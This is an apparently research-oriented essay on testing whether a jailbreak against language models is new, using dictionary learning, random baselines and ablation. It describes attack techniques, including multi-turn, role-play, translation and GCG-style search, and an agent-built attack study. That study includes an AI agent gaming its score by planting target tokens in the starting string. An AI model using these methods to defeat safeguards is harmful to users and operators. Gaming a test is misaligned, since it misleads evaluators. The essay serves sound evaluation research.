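The first term keeps the number of patterns small, and the second keeps the change to the picture small. In the third, f is the image classifier, t is a wrong label, and H measures how far the classifier is from giving that label. None of the terms rewards resemblance to an earlier attack, so the atoms are there because they help to fool the classifier.

In their first experiment, Frecon and colleagues learned eight atoms from 128 pictures, froze them, and attacked 128 other pictures by changing only the weights. One example needed only two atoms to push a picture of a frog towards the label "deer". They later attacked a larger classifier and fooled it on 91% of small pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection, compared with 55% to 77% for four other attacks. On the harder ImageNet collection, their method's success rate was only 38%. It also changed the pictures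 more than the three attacks that design a separate perturbation for each picture. A later version of *Adversarial Dictionary Learning* reports that the atoms also worked well on classifiers with other designs.

Rebuilding an attack from the dictionary's atoms doesn't test whether the attack is new, because the dictionary isn't a record of what other people had published. But anyone who doubts that an atom matters can add it to a picture and see what the classifier does. Two atoms added together can be tested the same way.

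For some image attacks, researchers can work out when a reconstruction will identify the right components. In *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022) started with an attacked image and tried to recover both the original and the type of attack. One type changes only the pixel to which the classifier is most sensitive, another changes pixels in proportion to their sensitivity, and a third changes every pixel by the same amount. Their dictionary has a separate block of atoms for each type. They derived geometric conditions under which the method finds the correct block, and it worked well in their tests on digits and faces. But the guarantee assumes that the attack is one of the listed types and that it works by adding something to the image. Disputes about novelty are usually about whether the first assumption is true, and jailbreaks don't satisfy the second.

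### Adding descriptions doesn't make an attack

When a dictionary is built from text descriptions of attacks, a combination such as 0.7 times "role-play" plus 0.6 times "encoding" is a list of numbers, which can't be sent to a chatbot as a prompt. Even if software turned the numbers back into words, they would only describe an attack, and someone would still have to write the prompt. Writing it is often the difficult part, as it was for GCG, whose main elements were already familiar.

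Negative weights make sense for images, since you can subtract a pattern of green pixels from a picture, and the frog attack did something like this. But it's hard to say what −0.5 units of role-play would mean in an attack. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues allowed only weights of zero or more to keep the results interpretable, and reviewers of attacks should do the same.

A sum can also reconstruct well without being a sensible example of anything. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, trained a network to compress and rebuild handwritten 0s and 1s. They found an image that mixed features of both digits and had a reconstruction error of 0.022, while the lowest error for any real digit in the training data was 1.61. Their network wasn't a sparse dictionary. The problem appeared with only some random starting points, so it's also worth learning the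 dictionary several times from different ones.

### What must hold before "not new" follows

A good reconstruction supports the claim that an attack is not new in technique if four conditions hold:

- The description keeps whatever makes the attack work.
- The description was not written in the vocabulary of known techniques.
- The residual is inert, so the attack works about as well without whatever the residual stands for.
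- An attack made only from the matched parts works when someone runs it.

The dictionary must also be unable to rebuild just anything, which takes separate checks.

In the four-dimensional example, the result depends heavily on how the attack is described. If the writer leaves out the component on the fourth axis, which is the attack's only unfamiliar part, the vector becomes (0.7, 0.6, 0.1) and the same two atoms explain 98.8% of it, even though the attack hasn't changed. One way to check for omissions is to ask a second tester who hasn't seen the attack to recreate it from the description. If several attempts fail, the description probably left out something important.

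Describing an attack with the names of known techniques can easily hide whatever is new in it. Someone with a list of techniques will tend to describe an attack as "role-play combined with encoding", and the dictionary will then return role-play and encoding because the description already named them. A language model that has read the jailbreak literature may do this without a list. A better description says in plain words what the attacker writes at each stage and how the model responds, with no technique names. All the attacks in the record need descriptions in the same style, or the residual will partly measure differences in style. If the explained variance is 95% with technique names and 70% without them, the 95% is poor evidence that the attack is a recombination.

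To find out what the residual represents, the reviewer can delete one sentence of the description at a time and recompute it. The sentence whose removal shrinks the residual most is its likely source. The reviewer then removes the corresponding feature from the attack and runs it again. If the success rate barely changes, the attack doesn't depend on that feature. Sometimes the residual comes only from a rare word. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that different models' representations agree less on rare words than on common ones, which they attribute to noise from scarce training data. Replacing a rare word with a common one is easy, so the reviewer can try that first.

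The final condition is the hardest to meet and the most convincing. If the original attack succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts, and testers using only the matched techniques write versions that succeed in 57, the critic has a strong case that the attack is a recombination. If their versions succeed in only 8, the reconstruction has missed something, which could be a component or the way the components fit together. The testers should write several versions, since one can fail just because it is badly written. They should also use a model on which each technique usually fails by itself. Otherwise the 57 successes may be due to role-play alone, and the testers would learn little about the original attack.

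Even when all four conditions hold, the conclusion covers only the attack's technique. The attack could still use a new search method or exploit a new vulnerability, because neither has to appear in a list of components. A poor reconstruction doesn't prove that the technique is new, because the dictionary may be too small, λ may be too large, or the record may have a gap.

### Rebuilding Attack T

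T became public on June 1, 2026, so its dictionary should use only earlier attacks. Suppose T is first described as "a multi-turn attack that uses translation". Two atoms explain 93% of that description (the figures here are invented). One comes from attacks such as Crescendo that spread a request over several turns, and the other from attacks that translate a request into a rare language.

The second match is wrong because T uses translation as an excuse rather than a disguise. The match was based only on the word "translation" appearing in both descriptions.

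The reviewer now has all the attacks redescribed without technique names. In T's new description, the user sets up a language lesson, asks for a small piece of text at each turn, and gives each piece its own harmless purpose as practice material. With a dictionary learned from the new descriptions, the best two atoms are the multi-turn one and one for fictional settings, and together they explain 76%. Deleting the words about each piece's own purpose shrinks the residual more than any other change.

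Testers can check the critic's claim that T is not new in technique in two ways. They can write versions of T that keep the language lesson and the multiple turns but give the separate pieces no purpose of their own. They can also build an attack from a known fictional setting and a known multi-turn method, with no language lesson. If both kinds succeed about as often as T, the claim has good support. If both usually fail, the claim doesn't hold up, and raising the 76% figure to 93% would not change that.

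## Checking that the parts could not rebuild anything

Two atoms learned from the record explain 76% of Attack T's second description. To interpret that figure, the critic needs to know how much the same dictionary explains of descriptions of things that aren't made of known attacks. If it also explains 76% of a description of someone asking for a cake recipe, the critic has learned very little about T.

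A dictionary with enough independent atoms can rebuild anything. If a space has d dimensions, d independent atoms span it, so every vector in the space is exactly a weighted sum of them and the residual is always zero. In the earlier four-dimensional example, adding an atom along the empty fourth axis would raise the explained variance to 100% for the disputed attack and for every other attack described by four numbers. A perfect fit would therefore not help a critic show whether an attack was new or a recombination, just as placing it in a catch-all category would not.

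### How far sparsity helps

Critics can reply that sparse reconstruction can't fit everything because it allows only a few active atoms. The strength of this reply depends on how many atoms there are to choose from.

Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues (2006), in *Denoising by Sparse Approximation*, illustrate this in two dimensions. If a dictionary has three atoms and only one may be active, every reconstruction lies on one of three lines through the origin, and many points are far from all three. With 100 atoms there are 100 lines, and almost every point is close to one of them, so the one-atom limit hardly restricts anything.

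Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, proved a general version for spaces with very many dimensions. If the number of atoms grows exponentially with the dimension, however slowly, there is a dictionary in which every vector is close to a sum of a few atoms. Their proof adds one atom at a time, and each atom leaves the same fraction of the remaining squared length unexplained. With 1,000 well-placed atoms in 25 dimensions, that fraction is about 1,000^(−2/25), or 58%, so about 6% of the original squared length remains after five steps.

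They also note that a good dictionary of this sort should offer several alternative reconstructions of similar quality. This weakens a critic's claim that an attack "is" role-play plus encoding, because another pair of atoms may fit nearly as well. The reviewer can check by listing the ten best sets of atoms instead of only the best one. If the sets have little in common, the names in the best set are weak evidence of what the attack is made of.

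### What random atoms can explain

A rough formula shows when sparsity is a real restriction. Suppose the dictionary has m atoms pointing in random directions, k of them may be active, and the target is a vector of length 1 equally likely to point in any direction in d dimensions.

Any k atoms span a flat k-dimensional space, such as a line for one atom or a plane for two. The best reconstruction is the point in that space nearest to the target, and the residual is whatever the target has in the other d − k directions. For the squared residual to be smaller than some small number ε, the target has to be close to zero in all of those directions. The chance of this for one direction is roughly proportional to √ε, so for all of them together it is about

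(√ε)^(d−k) = ε^((d−k)/2)

There are C(m,k) ways to choose k atoms from m, and the software picks the best one. The best choice should typically reach the ε at which we expect one success among all the choices:

C(m,k) · ε^((d−k)/2) ≈ 1, so ε ≈ C(m,k)^(−2/(d−k))

There are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose k = 5 atoms from m = 1,000. In 768 dimensions, a common size for text embeddings, the exponent is −2/763 and the squared residual is about 0.925, so random atoms explain only about 7.5% of the target. In 25 dimensions, the exponent is −2/20 and the squared residual is about 0.05, so random atoms explain about 95%.

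| Dimension | Best 1 of 1,000 random atoms | Best 5 | Best 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2% | 7.5% | 13% |
| 100 | 13% | 47% | 70% |
| 50 | 25% | 73% | 93% |
| 25 | 44% | 95% | 99.9% |

This formula is a heuristic for evenly spread vectors. It drops constants, treats overlapping choices of atoms as independent, and uses an approximation that is most accurate when the residual is small. Fletcher and colleagues proved a related bound that includes the constants and holds for any dictionary. With the same numbers, their bound limits the average to about 11% in 768 dimensions and 97% in 25, so the rough formula is fairly close. In their simulations, which used one or two active atoms, random atoms did nearly as well as atoms placed as far apart as possible.

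Shrinking the dictionary alone helps only modestly. In 25 dimensions, the best five of 100 random atoms still explain about 84%, and the best five of 20 explain 62%. Reducing the number of active atoms as well helps more, since the best two of 20 explain only 37%.

### Counting the dimensions that matter

So five atoms explaining 76% of the variance would be remarkable in 768 dimensions and poor in 25. Although an embedding has 768 numbers, the descriptions may vary appreciably in far fewer directions. The number of those directions is the effective dimension, and it determines which case applies.

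One common measure is the participation ratio, which *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) defines from the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the principal directions of the data:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + ...)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ...)

The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, and d if d directions share it equally. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 36/18 = 2, so those three directions count as two.

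Text embeddings often have a low effective dimension. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-2 wrote 3,000 variations of a text from PubMed, a database of medical papers. The variations were embedded in 768 dimensions but had an intrinsic dimension (a related measure) of around 20. With two other language models, the figure ranged from 4 to 32, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. These were variations on one text, so a collection of different attacks should vary in more directions. But the reviewer has deliberately had every attack described in the same plain style, which lowers the dimension.

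The choice of embedding model also matters. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found intrinsic dimensions far below the nominal size for every model it tested. Some of these models take an instruction along with the text, and instructions for classification tended to give lower dimensions than instructions for search. A reviewer could therefore make attacks easier to rebuild by changing the instruction. The safest approach is to compute the effective dimension on the actual descriptions and report more than one measure of it. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), for example, computes the participation ratio and the number of directions needed to explain 95% and 99% of the variance.

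A low effective dimension doesn't make every attack rebuildable. The 95% figure applies to targets that lie within the same 25 directions as the atoms. If a new attack has a component in another direction, that component stays in the residual, provided that the description and the embedding capture it. A reviewer can easily destroy this evidence by accident by first compressing every vector to the 25 directions in which known attacks vary most, as Kang and colleagues did with their jailbreak activations. This removes anything the new attack has outside those directions before the reconstruction starts, and the remainder is easy to fit. Such compression may be harmless when choosing training data, but it is a serious mistake in a novelty test.

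### What the claim rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory should risk being wrong. If a theory rules out no possible observation, it can't fail a test, so passing one is no evidence for it. The claim "T is a sum of known parts" has this problem when the parts span the space, because every vector is then such a sum. If the sum can use only two atoms from a small dictionary, the claim rules out most vectors.

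Popper tried to measure this with a number. He defined a theory's dimension as the largest number of observations that can never refute it, whatever they turn out to be. Statistical learning has a similar number, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way, for at least one arrangement of the points. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009) compare the two in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* and find that they differ more than they seem to.

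No two distinct points on a chart with two axes can refute the theory that a straight line separates successful attacks from failed ones. Three points in a row can, if the outer two succeed and the middle one fails, so Popper's dimension is 2. But if the three points form a triangle, a line can separate the successes from the failures whatever the outcomes. No arrangement of four points allows this, so the VC dimension is 3. With flat boundaries in d dimensions, Popper's dimension stays at 2, because one arrangement of three points that can refute the theory is enough to limit it. The VC dimension depends on the most favourable arrangement, so it rises to d + 1.

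Corfield and colleagues think Popper made real mistakes, but they also suggest a charitable reading. VC theory suits someone who passively receives data from a fixed source and wants to predict more of the same, whereas Popper had in mind a researcher who looks for the case most likely to refute a theory. A novelty dispute is closer to Popper's situation, because the reviewer can choose the dictionary's test inputs and should include ones it ought to fail to rebuild.

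They also show that counting adjustable parts is a poor guide to how much a theory rules out. Popper treated sine waves as a simple family of curves, but a rule that labels points by whether a sine wave is above or below zero can produce every labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points by adjusting only the frequency. Similarly, a critic who rebuilds an attack from a single component hasn't necessarily made a claim that could easily have been wrong. A component such as "manipulates the context" will fit nearly every jailbreak.

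Balduzzi (2011), in *Falsification and future performance*, links how many possible results a family of rules excludes to how far its later predictions can be trusted. Suppose a family of rules predicts which of 1,000 prompts a defence will stop. It can produce only 2^10 of the 2^1000 possible sets of answers, and one of its rules gets all 1,000 prompts right. Balduzzi's version of a standard bound then guarantees, with 95% confidence, that this rule will be wrong on at most about 26% of future prompts. If the family can produce every possible set of answers, the bound exceeds 200%, so it guarantees nothing, however well the chosen rule fits.

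The bound concerns yes-or-no predictions, so it doesn't apply directly to reconstructing vectors. It also assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones, and attackers try to break that assumption. But a good fit supports a claim only to the extent that the fit could have been bad, which is why the guarantee disappears and why a spanning dictionary is useless.

### Trained dictionaries against random ones

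A dictionary learned from real data might avoid these problems if its atoms reflect real components. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests this in two ways.

They began with the artificial data described earlier, for which they knew the right answer. Each vector had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of the 3,200 known directions. They trained four designs of sparse autoencoder, which could also use about 20 of their 3,200 atoms at a time. When all the directions were equally common, three of the designs found almost none of them. In a more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

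The 71% looks much less impressive when compared with the random-atom formula, which predicts that the best 20 of 3,200 random atoms should explain about 95% of an evenly spread vector in 100 dimensions. Finding the best 20 is usually too slow, so autoencoders use a quick approximation. These dictionaries were large enough to explain a lot of variance without containing the right parts. Their failure on rare directions is especially worrying in a dispute about novelty, because the disputed component is likely to be rare.

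TopK was also the exception in the easier version, where it found nearly all the directions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its strict limit on the number of active atoms for each vector, which allows fewer alternative solutions. But TopK had no similar advantage on real data, and they regard its success as an artefact of the simplified setting.

Their second test used activations from two open language models, whose true components are unknown. They compared ordinary trained dictionaries with three versions in which some part stayed at or near its random starting values. In the first, the atoms never changed. In the second, the atoms could move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point. In the third, the part that decides which atoms are active never changed. If the usual measures of quality detect real components, the ordinary dictionaries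 should score much better on them than the other three.

Trained dictionaries scored only slightly higher than random versions on interpretability. To measure this, one language model reads passages that activate an atom and writes a description of the atom, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 further passages activate it. Trained dictionaries scored 0.90 and the best random version scored 0.87, while guessing would score 0.50. People who inspected some of the partly random atoms found sensible themes such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A convincing name for an atom, including a label like "role-play", is therefore weak evidence that the atom stands for a real component.

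The other results are more mixed than the headline comparison suggests. These are for one design, BatchTopK, on the small model Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 of 73,728 atoms active:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Recognising a concept from one atom | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random atoms that could move slightly | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
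| Fixed random atoms, spread like the data | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random atoms, spread evenly | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Random choice of when atoms are active | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single random baseline tested by Korznikov and colleagues matches trained dictionaries on every measure, and baselines with truly fixed atoms reconstruct far worse. Korznikov and colleagues say the baselines "match", but their headline figures take the best baseline for each measure. Across all their settings, the trained dictionary explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It was also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on recognising concepts and 20 of 30 on editing facts.

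The strongest baseline isn't very random either, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 still allows 36% of each atom's squared length to come from training. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows about 10%, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69. That is still well above the 0.43 for atoms that couldn't move at all, so even a little training raises the score considerably. A high score therefore means little until someone has run a random dictionary through the same test, as the researchers recommend, though the results don't show that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones.

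In the table, fixed random atoms explained 57% of the variance when the researchers drew them to match the spread of the data, but only 43% when they spread them evenly. Comparing a real dictionary with evenly spread random atoms therefore sets the baseline too low.

### Tests that the claim could fail

These results suggest several null baselines, which are scores from a dictionary or data that contains no relevant information. The simplest uses a random dictionary with as many atoms as the real one, drawn with the same spread as the known attacks, and allows the same number to be active. The reviewer generates 1,000 of these dictionaries and counts how many explain the disputed attack as well as the real one does. If 300 of them do, the real dictionary's score is unremarkable.

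A shuffled dictionary is a slightly stricter control because it reuses the real atoms' numbers. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used a control that shuffles the atoms of a trained autoencoder, so that each activation is paired with the wrong atom. But if the software computes new weights for every attack, reordering the atoms changes nothing. The reviewer should instead rotate the data to its principal directions, then swap numbers between atoms one coordinate at a time. This keeps the spread along each direction but breaks up the combinations that made each atom meaningful.

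Comparisons with random and shuffled atoms only test whether the dictionary has captured some pattern, which could just be how people describe prompts. To test whether it has captured anything specific to attacks, the reviewer can build a second dictionary of the same size from harmless prompts, such as requests for recipes, homework help or travel plans, with descriptions in the same style. If this dictionary rebuilds the attack nearly as well as the attack dictionary does, the fit is weak evidence that the attack recombines known ones. The reviewer can also use the attack dictionary to rebuild harmless prompts. If it scores 76% on them too, that score doesn't distinguish the attack from a harmless prompt.

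Both tests can be too harsh. Harmless prompts also use role-play and translation, so a dictionary built from them may contain real parts of an attack. A high score from this dictionary is a reason to check which atoms are active, but it doesn't prove that the attack is new.

A method can also fail every attack, old or new, so the reviewer needs some cases that should pass, such as a plain rewording of a known attack. In Chanin's audit, for example, one popular measure of dictionary quality gave a perfect dictionary, built from the known answers, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) ran a similar check on dictionaries for photographs, comparing trained dictionaries with an untrained one and with random activations. Only a few of the measures it examined clearly distinguished them, so these tests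 are hard but possible to pass.

### Fixing the rules and counting the bits

As with λ, the reviewer should fix the number of atoms, the number active, the description style and the pass marks before computing anything about the disputed attack. If each set of choices has a 5% chance of making a new attack look old, a critic who tries ten sets has about a 40% chance of getting at least one such result, assuming the attempts are independent.

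The number of active atoms is the most tempting setting to adjust because raising it nearly always improves the fit, but it can also make rare atoms less stable when the text is paraphrased. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raised the number of active atoms from 32 to 128 in dictionaries for the model GPT-2. Reconstruction error in the largest dictionaries fell from 1.35 to 0.89, while the chance that a rare atom stayed active after the text was paraphrased fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, averaged over dictionary sizes. Reviewers can run a similar test by paraphrasing the attack's description a few times and checking whether the same atoms become active again.

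Description length gives a more principled way to charge for flexibility. A reconstruction is a message that says which atoms to use and how much of each. Naming k atoms out of m takes log₂ C(m,k) bits, and each weight takes a few more, depending on how precisely one states it. The proof in Jeong and Kim's paper counts the message in this way. The alternative is to describe the vector directly, without a dictionary. For an evenly spread vector in d dimensions, doing this with a squared residual of ε takes about

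(d/2) · log₂(1/ε) bits

In the earlier example, five random atoms explained 95% of a vector in 25 dimensions. Naming them takes 43 bits, and their weights, at about 5 bits each, take another 25, for a total of 68. Describing the vector directly to the same accuracy takes only about 54 bits, so the atoms haven't helped. If two atoms from a dictionary of 20 explained 95% of the vector, they would take about 18 bits. That saving of 36 bits would be good evidence that the dictionary contains something relevant.

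On average, random atoms can't describe evenly spread vectors more compactly than the direct description does, though *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression* (2012) shows that carefully arranged sums of them can come close when the required accuracy is fairly high. A saving well above zero therefore has to come from structure that the dictionary and the attack share. That structure might be something as ordinary as writing style, so this count doesn't replace the harmless prompts.

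The message doesn't have to include the dictionary if the dictionary was fixed before the attack appeared. But if the critic adds an atom afterwards, the message has to include that atom. In 25 dimensions this adds 25 numbers, which would usually cancel any saving. The rule stops a critic from inventing a "known" component to fit the attack.

### A historical trial

The most direct test is to try the method on a kind of attack that is now widely accepted as having been new when it appeared. The reviewer learns a dictionary only from attacks published earlier, then tries to rebuild the attack from it. If the attack can be rebuilt as well as ordinary variants from the same period, the method would have misclassified a real advance as a recombination, so its result on today's attack is very weak evidence.

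The multi-turn attack Crescendo, from 2024, may be a better test case than the obvious candidate, GCG, if independent reviewers agree that Crescendo was new. GCG's clearest novelty was its search method, which a dictionary of techniques wouldn't cover. The record before GCG is also thin, with only three papers from early 2023 in the Palo Alto Networks audit, whereas a dictionary that stops at the end of 2023 could draw on a much fuller record. The reviewers should decide whether an attack was new before anyone runs the reconstruction. Otherwise it is too easy to drop the cases that went badly on the grounds that they weren't really new.

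A single trial can also succeed by luck. If the reviewer uses four attacks accepted as new and four ordinary variants, a method that can't tell them apart will still score all four variants above all four new attacks one time in 70. With one attack of each kind, it will rank them correctly half the time. In a large trial of this type, which used news stories, the method of Kasiviswanathan and colleagues ranked a novel story above a familiar one somewhat less than 80% of the time. Attacks are probably no easier to rank, since they are fewer and harder to describe.

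### Attack T's results

Suppose the dictionary behind T's 76% has 40 atoms, two may be active, and the descriptions have a participation ratio of 25. The random-atom formula predicts about 44% by chance. Before running anything, the reviewer sets three pass marks:

- The real dictionary must explain T better than at least 95% of random dictionaries do.
- It must explain T at least 15 percentage points better than the harmless-prompt dictionary does.
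- In the historical trial, ordinary variants must average at least 20 points more than attacks accepted as new.

The table gives the explained variance in each case. All the numbers are invented. The dictionary of known attacks used for each attack includes only those that came before it.

| Dictionary | Attack T | Four ordinary variants | Four attacks accepted as new | Twenty harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
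| Known attacks | 76% | 88% | 58% | 52% |
| Random (average of 1,000) | 45% | 44% | 45% | 46% |
| Shuffled (average of 1,000) | 47% | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Harmless prompts | 71% | 55% | 50% | 85% |

The method does well, since it scores 30 points higher on ordinary variants than on attacks accepted as new and doesn't rebuild harmless prompts much better than chance. T also passes the first mark easily. The best of the 1,000 random dictionaries explains only 61% of it.

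T fails the second. The harmless-prompt dictionary explains 71% of it, only 5 percentage points less than the dictionary of known attacks. The active atoms stand for language practice and step-by-step exercises. T's description resembles an ordinary language lesson because the attack is disguised as one, and the match with known fictional settings may reflect little more than that disguise. The bit count supports this, since the two known-attack atoms save only about 6 bits on T, compared with 18 or 19 on a typical variant.

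So the 76% doesn't support the critic's claim that T is not new in technique. It doesn't refute the claim either, because an old attack can also look like a lesson. If the critic proposes lowering the 15-point mark to 5, the reviewer should refuse, since the new mark would be based on the same result it is used to evaluate. The critic could instead propose the 5-point mark for the next disputed attack, or build a working version of T from the two known techniques.

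## Finding out what a combination adds

As well as building a version of T from known techniques, testers can take T apart to find out which components it needs and whether those components achieve more together than separately.

### Taking an attack apart

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the attack's components, meaning anything testers could remove or replace and still have something to run.
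2. Trace each component to the earliest dated source that describes it.
3. Remove one component at a time and measure how often the rest succeeds. Researchers call this ablation.
4. Compare the whole attack with the best version of each component, after spending equal effort on tuning them.

Even if tracing finds no earlier source for a component, the component doesn't make an attack new if the attack works just as well without it. Removing the component and rerunning the attack tests this.

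Deleting part of a prompt can make an attack fail for trivial reasons, such as the remaining text no longer making sense. Testers should instead replace the part with neutral text of about the same length, then adjust the rest of the prompt to work without the original part.

The drop in success rate when a component is removed can't be read as that component's share of the credit. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time, but only 20% without component A and 30% without component B. The drops are 60 and 50 points, which add up to 110, more than the attack's entire success rate. If instead either component is enough by itself, removing just one changes nothing, so someone who tests only single removals could conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination of components avoids both mistakes, but k components give 2^k versions (8 for three components, 1,024 for ten), so with a long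 list it makes sense to start by removing whole groups.

The last step matters because authors usually spend far more time tuning their own attack than the older ones they compare it with. An apparent gain from combining techniques may therefore come from the extra tuning.

### Attacks that AI agents assembled

*Claudini* (Panfilov et al., 2026) describes an unusually well-documented case, because AI agents made the attacks and left a record of every version. The agents had a library of 33 published methods, many of them descendants of GCG, along with each method's results. An agent would read the results, write a new search program, run it on a fixed computing budget, and use the outcome to plan its next attempt. Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

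The target in one test was an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tried them on 40 others. The best earlier method, I-GCG, fooled the classifier on 19 of the 40 (48%). The agent's best methods from two independent runs fooled it on 30 and 32 (75% and 80%).

Those figures probably overstate the agents' performance a little. For each run, the researchers report whichever version did best on the 40 test requests, and they seem to have tested the earlier methods with their published settings. An appendix also lists the first run's winner with a success rate of 40% instead of 75%, without explaining the difference.

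Another experiment included tuned rivals. The task was to make a model output ten random tokens, which leaves no room for tricks that depend on the meaning of the target. The score is the loss, which falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the target. A loss of 0.12 means that the model typically gives each correct token a probability of about 89%, while a loss of 2.12 means about 12%. The researchers used a standard tuning program to try 100 settings for each of 25 earlier methods. These are some of the losses on targets that the agent had not seen:

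| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Average over five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG, published settings | 4.04 | 3.69 | 2.05 | 3.43 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 1.86 | 2.51 |
| ADC, published settings | 8.62 | 6.63 | 0.27 | 4.47 |
| ADC, tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 | 1.27 | 6.03 |
| Claude's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.41 | 1.85 |

On average, version 82 beat the published I-GCG by 1.58, but tuning I-GCG reduced that gap by 0.92. More than half of the apparent advance would have come from comparing a tuned method with an untuned one. Panfilov and colleagues warn about this and ask anyone who proposes a new attack either to tune the older ones with an agent too or to give every method the same tuning.

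The researchers tuned the older methods only on Qwen, which made ADC worse on the other models in the table. Version 82 also did worse than tuned I-GCG on Llama-2 and worse than the published ADC on Gemma-2, so how much the combination adds depends on the model.

Tuning explains only part of the gain. The researchers also tried the agents' methods on prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist it. The best ones succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best tuned earlier method succeeded on 82%, although the agents had never worked on that model or task.

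### Where the parts came from

Version 82 has three ingredients. ADC, a method from 2024, starts with blends of many tokens and gradually narrows each blend to a single one. LSGM, which comes from the I-GCG paper, rescales the signals that guide the search. The third ingredient is a different way of adding up the loss. The agent's record happens to include versions that lack one of them:

| Ingredients | Best loss on Qwen during development | Extra versions that only changed settings |
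|---|---|---|
| ADC, LSGM and the new sum | 0.12 | 46 |
| ADC and LSGM | 0.54 | 7 |
| ADC and the new sum | 9.11 | 3 |
| LSGM with PGD, another blending method, in place of ADC | 8.66 | 0 |

The agent tuned some versions much more than others, so comparing them doesn't cleanly show the effect of removing a component. But the gap between 0.54 and 9.11 is so large that LSGM is very likely essential. According to the appendix, the new sum has the same effect as changing the learning rate, an ordinary setting, so it is more tuning rather than a third component.

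Most of the other strong methods have similar histories. The agents merged two or more published methods, then produced long series of variants with different settings. According to Panfilov and colleagues, new ideas were rare and were mostly ways to escape dead ends. For example, when one search stopped improving, the program replaced a few tokens at random and continued.

Even some of those ideas are new only by comparison with other attacks. The method that scored 80% periodically disturbs its best string and searches again from there. This approach is called iterated local search, and the paper cites a 2003 handbook chapter for it. It counts as new only if the record is limited to attacks on language models and leaves out general work on optimisation.

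The escape ideas also weren't behind every success. Version 82 doesn't use them, and a later version that added them to ADC reached a loss of only 0.37. The 80% method does use one, but we can't tell from its ancestry how much of the 80% depends on it. To find out, somebody would have to run the same method without the disturbances.

The researchers also tried removing the library. Claude reached a best loss of 2.12 when it started with only GCG, compared with 0.12 when it had all 33 methods. GPT-5.5 reached 6.03 with only GCG and 1.06 with all 33. The agents clearly relied on earlier work. Even in the GCG-only run, Claude had internet access and used another published method it found online.

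A low loss can also come from exploiting the test. In one version, GPT-5.5 put the target tokens into the attack's starting string, which gave a loss of 0.04 on unseen targets, lower than any other method in that comparison. That version did worse than the best tuned older method on the prompt-injection test. The researchers had already excluded it from the main comparison. Testing a supposed advance on a second task is an easy way to catch such cases.

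### Novel algorithms without fundamental novelty

The abstract of *Claudini* calls the agents' algorithms novel, while the discussion reports no "fundamental algorithmic novelty". These statements are compatible because they rely on different descriptions of the algorithms. Version 82 matches nothing in the library when described as a complete program, but it matches both ADC and LSGM when described as a list of ideas. The complete program is the description to use for judging whether agents can improve on published attacks, and the list of ideas is the one for judging whether they have original ideas. By Rando's distinction, the agents' algorithms are better attacks on a known vulnerability.

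Panfilov and colleagues think their experimental setup may explain the lack of new ideas. Their agents had to run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a person can try part of an idea, see where it fails and develop some intuition. This is plausible, but they didn't test a different setup. Stronger models have also appeared since, so these results don't establish the limit of what agents can invent.

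### Measuring whether the parts work together

Suppose technique A succeeds on 30% of requests and technique B on 20%. If their successes are independent, both fail on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of requests, so trying both should succeed on 44%:

A + B − AB = 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.44

If a prompt that combines A and B succeeds on 80% of requests, the extra 36 percentage points may come from an effect that A and B have together but neither has alone.

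Researchers who test pesticide mixtures use the same formula, often calling it the Colby method. In *Assessment of Assertions of Synergy as a Basis for Inventive Step*, De Corte and Ward explain its limits to patent examiners. Both work for Syngenta, which makes such products.

They mainly warn that the formula is only right for things that act independently. Suppose 200 grams of a substance has a 60% effect. The formula predicts 84% for two such doses, but the real effect of 400 grams could be 92% or 75%, depending on how steeply the effect rises with dose, so the substance could appear to reinforce or weaken itself. Similarly, two role-play stories in one prompt may be a larger dose of one technique.

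Independence is also doubtful for attacks because some requests are easier than others. Trying both A and B succeeds on just 30% of requests if B works only where A also works, and on 50% if they never work on the same request. Testers can find the actual figure by running A and B on the same requests and counting how many at least one of them succeeds on. That figure can't exceed 50%, so a combination that succeeds on 80% must be succeeding on many requests where both parts failed.

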